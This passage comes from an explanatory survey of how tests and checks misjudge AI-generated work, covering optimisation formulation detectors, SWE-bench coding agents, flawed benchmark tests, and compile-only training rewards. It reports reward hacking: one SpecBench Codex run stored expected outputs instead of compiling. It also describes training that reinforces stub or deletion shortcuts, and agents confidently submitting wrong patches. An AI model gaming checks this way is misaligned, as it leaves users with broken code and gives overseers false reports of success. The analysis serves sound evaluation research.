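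To see how often this happens, Li and Hai rebuilt ReLoop's test and ran it on their 326 correct formulations, and it flagged 54.9% of them. They also prove that changing the threshold can't solve the problem. For any threshold above zero, some correct formulations have a tighter constraint that keeps the tested one from binding, so the optimum doesn't move and the test flags them. At a threshold of zero, the test never flags anything.

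False alarms can lower accuracy if software acts on them. In one experiment, a small Qwen model wrote eight formulations for each problem in an easy set, and software picked the most common optimal value. That value was correct for 43.6% of the problems. When the software first discarded the formulations that the threshold test had flagged, the figure fell to 29.8%. Li and Hai tested only ReLoop's detector, so these results don't show how much harm its repairs would do.

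Their own method uses tests that a correct formulation can't fail. For example, a larger budget can never make the best plan worse, because the old plan is still allowed. If raising the budget worsens the optimum, the formulation must be wrong. Another test sets a capacity to zero, but only when this should make the problem infeasible. If the factory had promised a customer five units of the first product, a demand cap of zero would contradict that promise, so a formulation that still returned a plan would have to be missing the cap.

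The table compares this method with the threshold test on six kinds of planted error. A reference here is a correct formulation that the software can use to work out what should happen.

| Planted error | Right optimum despite the error | Flagged by threshold test | Flagged by Li and Hai, with reference | Flagged by Li and Hai, without reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint missing | 42% | 86.8% | 42.9% | 0% |
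| Coefficients of two products swapped | 33% | 78.5% | 27.1% | 26.8% |
| Term missing from the objective | 15% | 89.8% | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| Limits of two constraints swapped | 12% | 62.9% | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| "At most" and "at least" swapped | 5% | 63.6% | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Maximise and minimise swapped | 1% | 56.4% | 100% | 100% |
| None (correct formulation) | – | 54.9% | 0% | 0% |

The threshold test finds more errors in most rows, but it also flags 54.9% of correct formulations (last row). It flags a swap of maximise and minimise only slightly more often than that. It is most informative about missing constraints and missing terms, which it was designed to find.

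Li and Hai's method never flags a correct formulation in this experiment, but without a reference it finds no missing constraints. The software then derives the expected effect of zero capacity from the formulation it is testing, so a missing constraint can't affect the expected result. Even with a reference, the method would not detect the missing demand cap in the original factory problem. Making nothing is always an allowed plan there, so setting the cap to zero never makes the problem infeasible.

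Avoiding false alarms also depends on labelling the numbers in the description correctly. In the Qwen experiment, a language model supplied these labels. Most of the 155 formulations flagged as suspicious were false alarms caused by its mistakes, such as labelling an amount per unit as a total requirement.

Another language model can compare a formulation directly with the problem description and detect a missing constraint whether or not it binds. In a test with 132 faulty and 60 correct formulations, DeepSeek-V4-flash flagged 91.7% of the faulty ones and 20% of the correct ones. Li and Hai's method flagged 47.7% of the faulty ones and none of the correct ones. Most of DeepSeek-V4-flash's false positives were formulations flagged for allowing fractional quantities when the reference did not require whole numbers.

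## Repository repair: agents that run tests and still submit wrong patches

A coding agent is a language model that works in many steps and uses tools such as a command line. It can run the tests that a software project's developers wrote, but these are of limited help with a new bug report because the project usually passed them while the bug was there. They can show that a repair has broken something else, but they seldom show that it fixed the bug.

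The agent starts with the bug report and a copy of the code. It searches and reads files, often writes a short script that reproduces the fault, edits the code, runs the script and some tests, and revises its work until it decides to submit its set of changes, called a patch. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) describes two attempts at a one-line fix in the web framework Django, which was dropping digits from precise decimal numbers. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the agent read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit, checked it several times and submitted a correct patch. With GPT-4, the same agent software took almost as many steps and found the right file, but its edits produced 28 syntax errors, it never ran the project's tests, and its patch was wrong.

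The Django bug comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. People screened these reports from a larger benchmark, SWE-bench. To grade a patch, software applies it to a clean copy of the project and runs held-out tests. Some of these check the reported bug, and others check that existing features still work. A task counts as resolved if the patch passes both kinds. An attempt can therefore look successful in three different ways:

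| Event | What it shows |
|---|---|
| A test run passes | The code does what the tests in that run check |
| The agent submits a patch | The agent has stopped and left some change to the code |
| The patch passes the held-out tests | The code does what the graders' tests check |

### How often agents run tests

*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench tasks. The records cover 15 combinations of agent software and model, four of them on two sets of tasks, which makes 19 groups. On average, agents ran tests 8.8 times per task, with a range of 2.0 to 18.7, and 57.9% of runs passed. These averages give each group equal weight, although one has only 115 records and others have 500.

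A failed test run isn't necessarily a bad sign, since a test that reproduces the bug should fail until the agent fixes it. Runs late in an attempt passed more often than early ones. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the agent software OpenHands, for instance, the pass rate rose from 42% to 72%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the rate rises because agents come to understand the problem better and write better tests. It would also rise if agents reproduced the bug first and checked their repair afterwards.

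### Repair without running the project

To measure what execution contributes, Lin and colleagues gave three agents the same 200 tasks with different levels of access to execution. Half the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and half from SWE-bench Lite, another selection from the same benchmark. At the strictest level, the agent was prompted not to run tests and lacked the packages the project needs, but it could still read and edit files and run simple Python commands. The table compares this level with unlimited execution.

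| Agent and model | Tasks | Resolved without execution, of 100 | Resolved with unlimited execution, of 100 | Tokens saved without execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lite | 63 | 64 | 56% |
| | Verified | 64 | 67 | 62% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Lite | 74 | 73 | 14% |
| | Verified | 73 | 75 | 1% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Lite | 7 | 6 | 26% |
| | Verified | 13 | 14 | 68% |

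The two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, resolved 274 of 400 tasks without execution and 279 with it, a difference of 1.25 percentage points. In 16 cases the agent succeeded only without execution, and in 21 only with it. A rough 95% confidence interval based on these counts runs from −1.7 to 4.2 points, so execution could still have a modest benefit. Lin and colleagues tested whether the two conditions were equivalent to within 5 points and could confirm this for only one of the six rows.

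The ban did not fully stop Claude Code from running tests. It tried about 0.8 times per task and got a usable result about 0.4 times, compared with about five times when execution was unlimited. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the Verified tasks with software that blocked the test commands. Claude Code then resolved 63 of 100, four fewer than with unlimited execution. This gap could also be due to chance, but the result gives no reason to think that the forbidden runs had masked a large benefit from running tests.

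The difference may also be small because the models remember the fixes. The bug reports and their fixes are public, and a model that has seen a fix in training has less need to run anything. Claude Code's patches were identical in the two conditions for 24% of tasks and Codex's for 1%, which is evidence against word-for-word recall. But a model could remember which file to change and roughly how, and still write a different patch each time. Lin and colleagues also point out that the training of OpenCode's Qwen model ended before SWE-bench Verified appeared. This is weak evidence against memorization, because Verified is a selection from an older benchmark whose fixes were already public.

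Banning execution cut Claude Code's token use by more than half and its running time by about half, for example from 1,234 to 573 seconds per task on Verified. Codex saved few tokens and little time. With any agent, a ban also means the user doesn't have to maintain a working installation of every project.

OpenCode did best when the prompt gave it a budget of one test run. It resolved 14 of the Lite tasks and 17 of the Verified tasks, more than with no execution or unlimited execution. With unlimited execution, it often failed to produce a patch. Lin and colleagues think that test output filled the model's context, the limited amount of text it can consider at once.

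### Why the test runs changed so little

Lin and colleagues give two main reasons. The first is that the commercial agents could find the faulty code by reading. In the tasks that Claude Code resolved in both conditions, it edited a correct file about 97% of the time with execution and 98% without. With execution, it tried to reproduce the bug before editing in 55% of these tasks. Only 80 of its 164 reproduction runs gave any clue to where the fault was. The others failed because of installation problems or printed nothing useful.

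The second reason is that test runs after an edit often did not expose a wrong patch. Lin and colleagues looked at tasks that an agent failed in both conditions and where it had tested its edits. At least one of the agent's own test runs passed in 81% of these tasks for Claude Code and in all of them for Codex. That criterion is easy to meet, since an agent may run many tests, including old ones unrelated to the bug. The paper's counts are also inconsistent, with 58 failed tasks for Claude Code in one place and 84 in another.

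Codex's test runs passed 51.7% of the time on tasks it resolved and 55.6% of the time on tasks it failed. For Claude Code, the figures were 48.6% and 40.7%. A passing run was therefore weak evidence that the patch was right.

On the 13 Verified tasks whose reference fix changes at least four separate blocks of code, Claude Code resolved six without execution and three with it. Lin and colleagues conclude that their data refute the idea that execution helps more as bugs become more complex. A difference of three tasks is too small to refute the idea, but nothing in their results supports it.

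In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied the narrower question of whether writing new test files helps an agent. They compared six models on all 500 Verified tasks with the same simple agent software. GPT-5.2 wrote test files for 2.4% of the tasks and resolved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and resolved 63.4%. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show what the tests contributed.

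A fairer comparison changed the prompt for four of the models to encourage or discourage new test files. This made the agent start or stop writing them on 36.8% to 93.2% of tasks, depending on the model. The number of resolved tasks changed by at most 13 of 500, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Agents without new test files can still run the project's own tests or a quick command, so this experiment restricted them less than the ban on execution did. The test files contained more statements that print a value than statements that check one, so agents seem to have used them largely to see what the code was doing.

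### Five submissions and no correct patch

An agent may fail a task once by bad luck, so in *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times each on each of 50 Verified tasks, for 250 runs per model. All four are now older, and newer models may well have different rates.

| Model | Runs with a patch submitted | Runs resolved | Tasks with five submissions, none resolved | Mehta's failure rate | Submitted patches that were wrong |
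|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% | 28% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% | 82% |

Mehta uses the term "silent semantic failure" for a task on which a model submits a patch in all five runs and resolves none. The failure rate is the share of unsuccessful runs that come from such tasks:

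failure rate = 5 × (tasks with five submissions and none resolved) / (all runs that did not resolve their task)

GPT-5 had 19 such tasks and 139 unsuccessful runs, so its rate is 95/139, or 68%. Any non-empty patch counts as a submission, even if the agent never ran the code or the patched program crashes. The rate therefore differs from the silent error rate, which counts only programs that ran without error.

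The formula also leaves out wrong patches for tasks that the model resolved at least once. All 139 of GPT-5's failures are invisible to anyone who monitors only submissions, because GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run. Mehta puts the share at over two thirds. The last column, calculated from the submission and resolution rates, includes the wrong patches that the formula omits. It gives the chance that a submitted patch is wrong, which matters more to someone deciding whether to accept one.

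Gemini's failure rate is low partly because some of its runs don't finish. On one task, it repeated the same search commands in all five runs until it reached the 250-step limit. Mehta describes Gemini as failing honestly, by abstaining, but these runs are hard to describe as a decision to abstain. The user does at least learn that there is no repair.

Mehta attributes the repeated failures to misreadings of the bug report. One report concerns Astropy, an astronomy library that converts certain arrays to another type when a user adds them to a table. The right fix removes the conversion, but Claude kept it and added a warning about a future change. All five of its patches failed. GPT-5 made the same mistake in about 7 steps per run, compared with Claude's 30 to 50.

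To show that this is a general pattern, Mehta measured how similar the five wrong patches for a task were. For GPT-5, the average text overlap was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.01 for patches from different tasks. An overlap of 0.27 is too low to support Mehta's description of the wrong patches as nearly identical, and 0.01 is a weak baseline because patches for different tasks naturally have little in common. Across all tasks, including those it resolved, GPT-5's patches for the same task had an average overlap of 0.29, so the wrong patches were no more alike than its patches in general. The Astropy case is good evidence of a repeated misreading, but on other tasks the model may have failed five times in different ways because the bug was too hard.

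In another test, Mehta applied the correct fix before the agent started, then gave the agent the original bug report. An agent that tried to reproduce the bug should have found that it was gone. Each model had 50 runs across 10 tasks and still submitted changes in 60% to 90% of those runs. Mehta counts any change as a mistake, so these figures may include harmless patches.

### Tests that share the model's misreading

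Suppose an agent reads the Astropy report as Claude did and writes a test that checks for the new warning. The test fails on the original code and passes once the agent adds the warning, which looks to the agent exactly like a successful repair. *REAgent* (2026), which describes a system that writes tests as part of repairing bugs, counts a bug-reproducing test as correct only if it fails on the original code and passes with the reference fix. The warning test would fail with the reference fix, but an agent at work doesn't have that fix to run the test against.

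A wrong test can also do harm when the program is right, because the model may change the code to pass the test. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, measured both effects on short, self-contained problems. They had four models from 2024 each write a program and ten tests per problem.

GPT-4o predicted the right output in 89.8% of its tests for HumanEval, and 59.1% of its sets of ten tests had no errors. If errors were spread randomly across the tests, only 34% of the sets would have none, so the errors were concentrated in certain problems. This could happen if the model misreads a problem and repeats the mistake in several tests, or if some problems have outputs that are hard to work out.

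When a program failed a test, the model saw the input, the expected output and the actual output, then revised the program. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen, Tao and colleagues also ran this loop with reference tests instead of the model's own. The table gives the share of HumanEval problems solved after up to two revisions, judged by an extended set of tests. The last column covers a different kind of feedback, described below.

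| Model | First program | Own tests | Reference tests | Intermediate values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.4% | 92.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 79.3% | 94.5% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 67.1% | 81.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 75.6% | 84.1% | 82.3% |

Every model did worse after debugging with its own tests and better after debugging with reference tests. Some of the advantage of reference tests came from stopping early, which the models' own tests often prevented. Of GPT-4o's first programs, 43.3% failed at least one of the model's own tests, but about three quarters of those programs were correct. Another 2.4% passed all ten tests but were wrong, and these made up a fifth of all the wrong programs.

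In one example, GPT-4o had to find the last position in a list where an element is smaller than the one before it. In the list 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, counting from zero, this is position 4. GPT-4o wrote a correct program, but one of its tests expected 1 instead of 4. When the program failed this test, the model reinterpreted the problem and rewrote the program to match, which made it wrong.

Chen, Tao and colleagues then withheld the expected output and the verdict. They gave the model only the test's input and the values of the program's variables after each block of code, and it had to judge whether those values made sense. In the example, GPT-4o followed the values through the list and kept its correct program. But the gains over the first program were small. On HumanEval, Llama and Qwen each gained 0.6 points, or one problem, while Claude solved three fewer. On MBPP, GPT-4o improved from 76.5%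 to 79.1%, while Llama fell from 71.2% to 69.6%. The main advantage over self-written tests was that the model broke fewer correct programs.

Self-written tests were more useful on harder problems, where most first programs were wrong and a failed test usually meant a real error. On the hardest group in LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, about 94% of the GPT-4o programs that failed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 23% on HumanEval. On the medium group, telling GPT-4o only that its program had failed raised its score from 33.1% to 41.1% after one revision. When the feedback included details of the failed test, the score rose only to 36.0%, presumably because some of those details were false.

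Bugs in a repository may be closer to these harder problems. *REAgent* reports that imperfect tests can still substantially improve repair. In Mehta's experiment, though, telling GPT-5 to write and run a failing test before its first edit barely changed the share of runs it resolved, which was 44.0% with the instruction and 44.4% without it. Runs took 17.2 steps instead of 10.5. The number of tasks with five submissions and none resolved fell from 19 to 16. But GPT-5 also ended about six runs without a patch, and one such run removes a task from this count, so the drop may not reflect better repairs.

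### When validation goes with success

Mehtiyev and Assunção studied 9,374 attempts by 19 agents on the Verified tasks. They found that agents that spent a larger share of their steps on validation, such as running tests, tended to resolve more tasks (a correlation of 0.50, where 1 would be a perfect match). One exception, an agent using ByteDance's Doubao model, resolved 78% of the tasks but spent only 0.1% of its steps on validation.

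The correlation doesn't show that validation caused the success. Stronger models may both validate more and write better patches, and Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that results depend mainly on the model. With Claude 4 Sonnet or Claude Opus 4.5, agents that used the same model but different software had the same outcome on 85% to 93% of tasks. The experiments that changed an agent's access to execution or its prompt are better evidence about cause, and they found little effect.

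Task difficulty can also mislead in the other direction, by making testing look unhelpful. Chen, Peng and colleagues found that agents ran their new test files an average of 6.45 times on tasks they failed, compared with 4.82 times on tasks they solved. Hard tasks lead to both more testing and more failures, so this doesn't necessarily mean that testing is useless. Mehtiyev and Assunção similarly found that every agent took more steps when it failed. But when they compared different agents on the same task, the successful ones took more steps, an average of 44.0 compared with 39.6 for the unsuccessful ones.

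The study also examined 12 tasks that none of the 19 agents resolved, although each required changing at most ten lines in one file. The best agent found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in ten. Its patches passed its own tests but usually changed the wrong part of the program.

One of these bugs was in Matplotlib, a plotting library. On high-resolution screens, Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution setting. Each time a user saved a figure and loaded it again, the doubled value doubled again, from 200 to 400, then to 800. The three-line reference fix restores the original value before saving. The agent instead edited four files to stop the display code from doubling the value in the first place. A held-out test can reject a patch like this because the patch is wrong, or because the test accepts only one particular repair.

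## Supplied tests: passing without solving the task, and failing despite solving it

A passed test is stronger evidence than a clean run because it also checks the output, but it covers only the inputs its author chose and relies on the author's judgment of which outputs are right. Tests written by the model can repeat its misreading of the task. Supplied tests avoid that problem, but they can still be wrong in two ways. A false acceptance is a wrong program that passes, usually because no test covers the case it gets wrong. A false rejection is a correct program that fails, usually because a test requires something the task never mentioned, like the unstated field name in the Eurostat benchmark.

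### Single features and whole systems

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a good score on visible tests can overstate the quality of a large program. Its 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent receives a specification, starter code and an average of 59 visible tests. The resulting program is then graded on an average of 93 held-out tests.

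Each visible test covers one feature. For a database, one test might join two tables and another might group rows. The held-out tests combine these features, for example in a query that joins two tables and then groups the rows. The specification tells the agent to expect such combinations, and a reference program passes both sets of tests. Zhao and colleagues define the gap as:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

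Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, passed nearly all the visible tests but had a gap of roughly 43 to 48 points. The gap hardly depended on how the surrounding software chose which version of the program to develop further. For Codex, the gap was largest when the software always kept the version with the best visible score. For OpenCode, which ran several other models, that method did better than a search across many branches. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so the newest ones may do better, but every model tested had a gap.

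The table shows four programs from the study.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler with stored outputs | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Genuine C compiler from the same search | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Database with separate code for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| C compiler built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

In the first row, Codex stored the right outputs for the known test programs and looked them up instead of compiling anything. The search software chose this version over the genuine compiler because its visible score was higher.

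Such deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the gap came from programs whose parts did not work together or that missed edge cases. In the database, the code that groups rows could not find columns from a joined table, although joining and grouping each worked separately.

Zhao and colleagues call the difference the "reward hacking gap", after the practice of raising a score without achieving what it should measure. They argue that any positive gap reflects gaming, which is too strong. Suppose each feature works on 95% of inputs and each held-out test needs four features. Even if the features work together perfectly, the program passes about 81% of these tests (0.95⁴), a gap of 14 points without any gaming. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, so a small gap doesn't prove quality.

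Some held-out tests also do more than combine features. For the compiler in the last row, 61 of the 299 held-out tests check that it rejects invalid programs, and these account for most of its 50 failures. Another 150 came from a public test suite that the compiler's developers had used to build it, so half the tests were not really held out.

Showing the agent tests that combine features does not reliably narrow the gap. It cut the gap from 35 to 9 points on one database task, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points.

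### Wrong patches that pass

Researchers found false acceptances in much simpler benchmarks years earlier. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which generated many more test inputs for HumanEval. The new tests exposed a lot of wrong code that had passed the original ones, and models' scores fell.

SWE-bench Verified has the same problem. Its tests come from the change that originally fixed each bug and were written to confirm that one fix. The benchmark runs only the test files that the fix modified. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran the rest of each project's tests on patches from three agents and found that 7.8% of the accepted patches failed. They also generated tests to find accepted patches that behave differently from the reference fix, and inspected a sample of these by hand.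 In total, they estimate that wrong patches raise the agents' scores by about 6 points.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. With automatic simplification switched off, SymPy rejected ordinary points because it misclassified their coordinates as imaginary. The patch disabled the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode, so SymPy accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

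Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used stronger tests, which rejected a higher share of accepted patches. A language model first wrote tests for code that the fix affects but the existing tests never run. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches that still passed, and further tests to reject them. Of 11,041 accepted patches from the top 30 agents, the stronger tests rejected 2,184, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth.

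Some of these rejections may be mistakes. In one example, Django had to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must contain text. The original test used a text password. Yu and colleagues added a test with a non-text password, such as a number, and 25 accepted patches failed it. But the bug report, as they summarise it, doesn't mention such passwords, so a developer could reasonably call the new test too strict.

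Tests in newer benchmarks also accept wrong work. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, in which the official tests for 6 of 66 tasks accepted a deliberately corrupted output. The audit counted only cases confirmed by running the tests, so it may have missed others.

A patch can also be correct without being good enough to use. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), project maintainers would not merge about half of the patches that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, adjusted this figure for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The figure is not a false acceptance rate, because maintainers judge more than correctness. The agents that wrote the patches date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments.

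### Right patches that fail

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because its tests rejected some correct solutions. OpenAI had audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the results below, with counts calculated from the percentages.

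| Main flaw | Tasks, of 138 |
|---|---|
| The tests require a particular implementation | 49 (35.5%) |
| The tests check behaviour the description leaves out | 26 (18.8%) |
| Other | 7 (5.1%) |
| Any of these | 82 (59.4%) |

One task in the first row is to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution without a function of that name fails.

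According to OpenAI's summary, at least 59.4% of the audited tasks have tests that reject correct solutions. But the detailed results include flaws in the tests, the task description or both, and only the first two rows, which total 54.3%, clearly involve tests that require too much. The audited tasks were also unusually hard for models, so neither figure applies to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, and the audit did not cover 362 of the 500. Even so, that share is well above the 5% to 10% of tasks that Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated were flawed in any way.

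A strict test can also favour a model that remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests depended on a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly require. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. According to the paper *SWE-Bench Pro*, an engineer had reviewed every problem and removed ambiguous tests. The day after the recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that in a random sample of 100 tasks, many tests barely checked the required feature. One feature was supposed to report whether a value was missing from a list, but its test expected "false" for a missing value, so a correct program would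 fail and a program with the original bug would pass.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate team of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither group reviewed the other 445 tasks, so the true share could be higher.

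The 30% of tasks counted as "broken" include some whose tests check too little, so the figure is not a false rejection rate. Checking too little was the main flaw in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. Excluding these tasks leaves about 23% to 25%, mostly with tests that are too strict or descriptions that omit or misstate what the tests require.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) checked both benchmarks with a different method. The method gives two language models each task's description and tests, and flags the task if both predict that some reasonable solution would fail the tests. It flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of those in Pro. On tasks whose status was already known from earlier audits or agents' results, it caught 89% of the flawed ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. These were clear cases, and the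 sound ones all came from Verified, so the figure for Pro is less certain.

On Verified, the top 30 agents solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. To check whether the flagged tasks were simply harder, Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the strict requirements and regraded 2,186 failed patches, 61% of which then passed. One flagged task requires Django to return exactly "0-0-0" for an impossibly large date, although the bug report requires only that it not crash.

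Looser tests let more patches through whether or not the original tests were too strict. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen the tests for tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of them the patches they inspected missed a case that the deleted requirement had covered. Loosening a test to stop it rejecting correct patches can make it accept wrong ones, so the 61% is an upper limit on the share of patches that were correct.

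### What a pass rate shows

Let *r* be the share of programs that are right, *a* the share of wrong programs that the tests accept and *b* the share of right programs that they reject. Then:

pass rate = *r*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *r*)*a*

The two errors push the pass rate in opposite directions and cancel only if (1 − *r*)*a* equals *rb*. Correcting a score requires both rates, and published figures are often too vague to provide them. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports an audit by Datacurve, the maker of a competing benchmark, in which a language model judged patches for 30 random SWE-bench Pro tasks. The tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time.

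If these figures are *a* and *b*, a pass rate of 50% means 61% of the programs were right, and no model could score above 76%. However, OpenAI reports that frontier models have reached 80.3%. If the figures are instead shares of all attempts, a pass rate of 50% means 65.5% were right. The error rates could also differ between models, especially if some remember the original fixes.

The two studies of the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified together give a rough range for the agents' average score, though the studies may not cover exactly the same agents.

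| Treatment of the test results | Average share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Accept them as they are | 73.6% |
| Remove patches that the stronger tests reject | 59.0% |
| Add patches that pass the looser tests | 82.5% |
| Do both | 67.9% |

Language models wrote both sets of new tests, so none of the corrected figures is the true score. Taken at face value, the studies suggest that about one in five accepted patches is wrong and up to about a third of failed patches are right. A pass rate of 73.6% could therefore mean a task accuracy anywhere from about 59% to 83%.

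An agent that scores higher on the same tests is not always better. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the top four agents scored within 2 points of each other, but the stronger tests lowered their scores by 12.0 to 16.6 points. With the looser tests, 28 of the 30 agents that Aggarwal and Hu examined changed rank. A lead of a few points on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an agent solves more of the tasks.

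In a loop that retries until the tests pass, false acceptances do more lasting harm than false rejections. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of being right, and the tests accept 10% of wrong programs and reject 20% of right ones. Each attempt then has a 16% chance of producing a right program that passes and an 8% chance of producing a wrong one that passes, so two-thirds of passing programs are right, however many attempts the loop allows. Eliminating false rejections would raise that share only to 71%, while eliminating false acceptances would raise it to 100%. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the checks for its own coding tasks, of which 24 rejected correct work and only two accepted incorrect work. Fixing those two would still help a retrying loop more.

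## Compile success as a training reward

Rewarding a wrong program during training makes the model more likely to write others like it, whereas accepting one in a retry loop gives the user a single wrong program. The reward therefore needs to separate right programs from wrong ones, but on some tasks the only automatic check available is whether the code compiles.

In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) studied this situation using failed builds of C and C++ projects. They trained Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an open coding model, on 1,110 failures, with no tests available, and evaluated it on another 400. The model received the compiler's error log and recent changes to the files named in the log. It could then take up to 50 steps to search, edit and compile the code. The projects had a median of 1,339 source files, but the median repair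 changed only three lines in one file.

Compilation is an example of weak feedback, meaning feedback that is reliable and available during training but checks only a necessary condition for success. A patch must compile to be a valid repair, but it may compile and still be wrong.

Suppose a colleague changes the C++ function `apply_discount` so that it needs the customer's country as well as the order. An existing call that passes only the order no longer compiles. The correct fix is to pass the country too. But the model could also delete the call, or add a stub that accepts only the order and returns the full price. All three patches compile, but with the last two, customers lose their discount.

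Li, Su and colleagues used a layered reward to tell such patches apart. A patch scores 0 if it doesn't compile, 0.5 if it compiles but doesn't properly repair the fault, and 1 if it does both. They used another language model, Kimi K2.5, to check whether a compiling patch does the same job as a reference patch. The reference is the developer's repair, trimmed to the changes the build needs.

### How GRPO scores eight attempts

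As in the mathematics experiments, GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation to get the attempt's advantage. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group contains two real fixes, three shortcuts that compile and three patches that don't compile. The table gives each patch's reward, with its advantage in brackets. Only real fixes receive the strict reward.

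| Patches in the group | Compile-only reward | Layered reward | Strict reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 real fixes | 1 (+0.77) | 1 (+1.44) | 1 (+1.73) |
| 3 shortcuts | 1 (+0.77) | 0.5 (+0.16) | 0 (−0.58) |
| 3 that do not compile | 0 (−1.29) | 0 (−1.12) | 0 (−0.58) |

The compile-only reward reinforces a shortcut as strongly as a real fix. The layered reward reinforces fixes much more than shortcuts, but it still slightly reinforces shortcuts because their reward of 0.5 is above the group's average of 0.4375. In a group of eight with *F* fixes and *N* patches that don't compile, a shortcut's reward exceeds the average by (*N* − *F*)/16, so shortcuts get a positive advantage whenever compile failures outnumber real fixes.

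This is most likely on hard problems. If the group has five shortcuts, three compile failures and no real fixes, the layered reward gives advantages of +0.77 and −1.29, the same as the compile-only reward. The size of the partial reward cancels out, as the size of the penalty for failed code did in mathematics. The strict reward would give every patch an advantage of zero, so the model would learn nothing from that group.

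As the model improves, the layered reward starts to discourage shortcuts. In a group with four fixes, three shortcuts and one compile failure, each fix has an advantage of +0.90, each shortcut −0.54 and the compile failure −1.98.

Technical faults can delay this change. If an attempt's container fails to start, for example, Li, Su and colleagues exclude the attempt from the update but still count it as a zero in the group's average. A few such zeros can lower the average below the reward for a shortcut.

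### Training on compilation alone

With the compile-only reward, the share of patches that compiled rose quickly and then fell. The share that were also correct stagnated or declined slightly, and more of the agent's edit commands failed. When the same untrained model was trained with the layered reward, both shares rose more steadily.

Li, Su and colleagues conclude that the compile-only reward pushed the model towards shortcuts. The lack of progress on correctness supports this, but the later fall in the compile rate fits less well. Deleting code and adding stubs should keep producing patches that compile, so a model that had learned to rely on these shortcuts should have kept its high compile rate. The training may have become unstable instead. The comparison also uses curves from only one training run per reward. Counting the deleted lines and stubs in the patches would have given more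 direct evidence of shortcuts.

### Half credit for compiling

Li, Su and colleagues then took a model partway through training with the layered reward and continued training it in three separate runs. One kept the layered reward, one switched to the strict reward, and one added scores for individual steps.

| Training | Right, of 400 | Compiled, of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 154 (38.5%) | – |
| Layered reward | 192 (48.0%) | 351 (87.75%) |
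| Layered, then strict reward | 190 (47.5%) | 337 (84.25%) |
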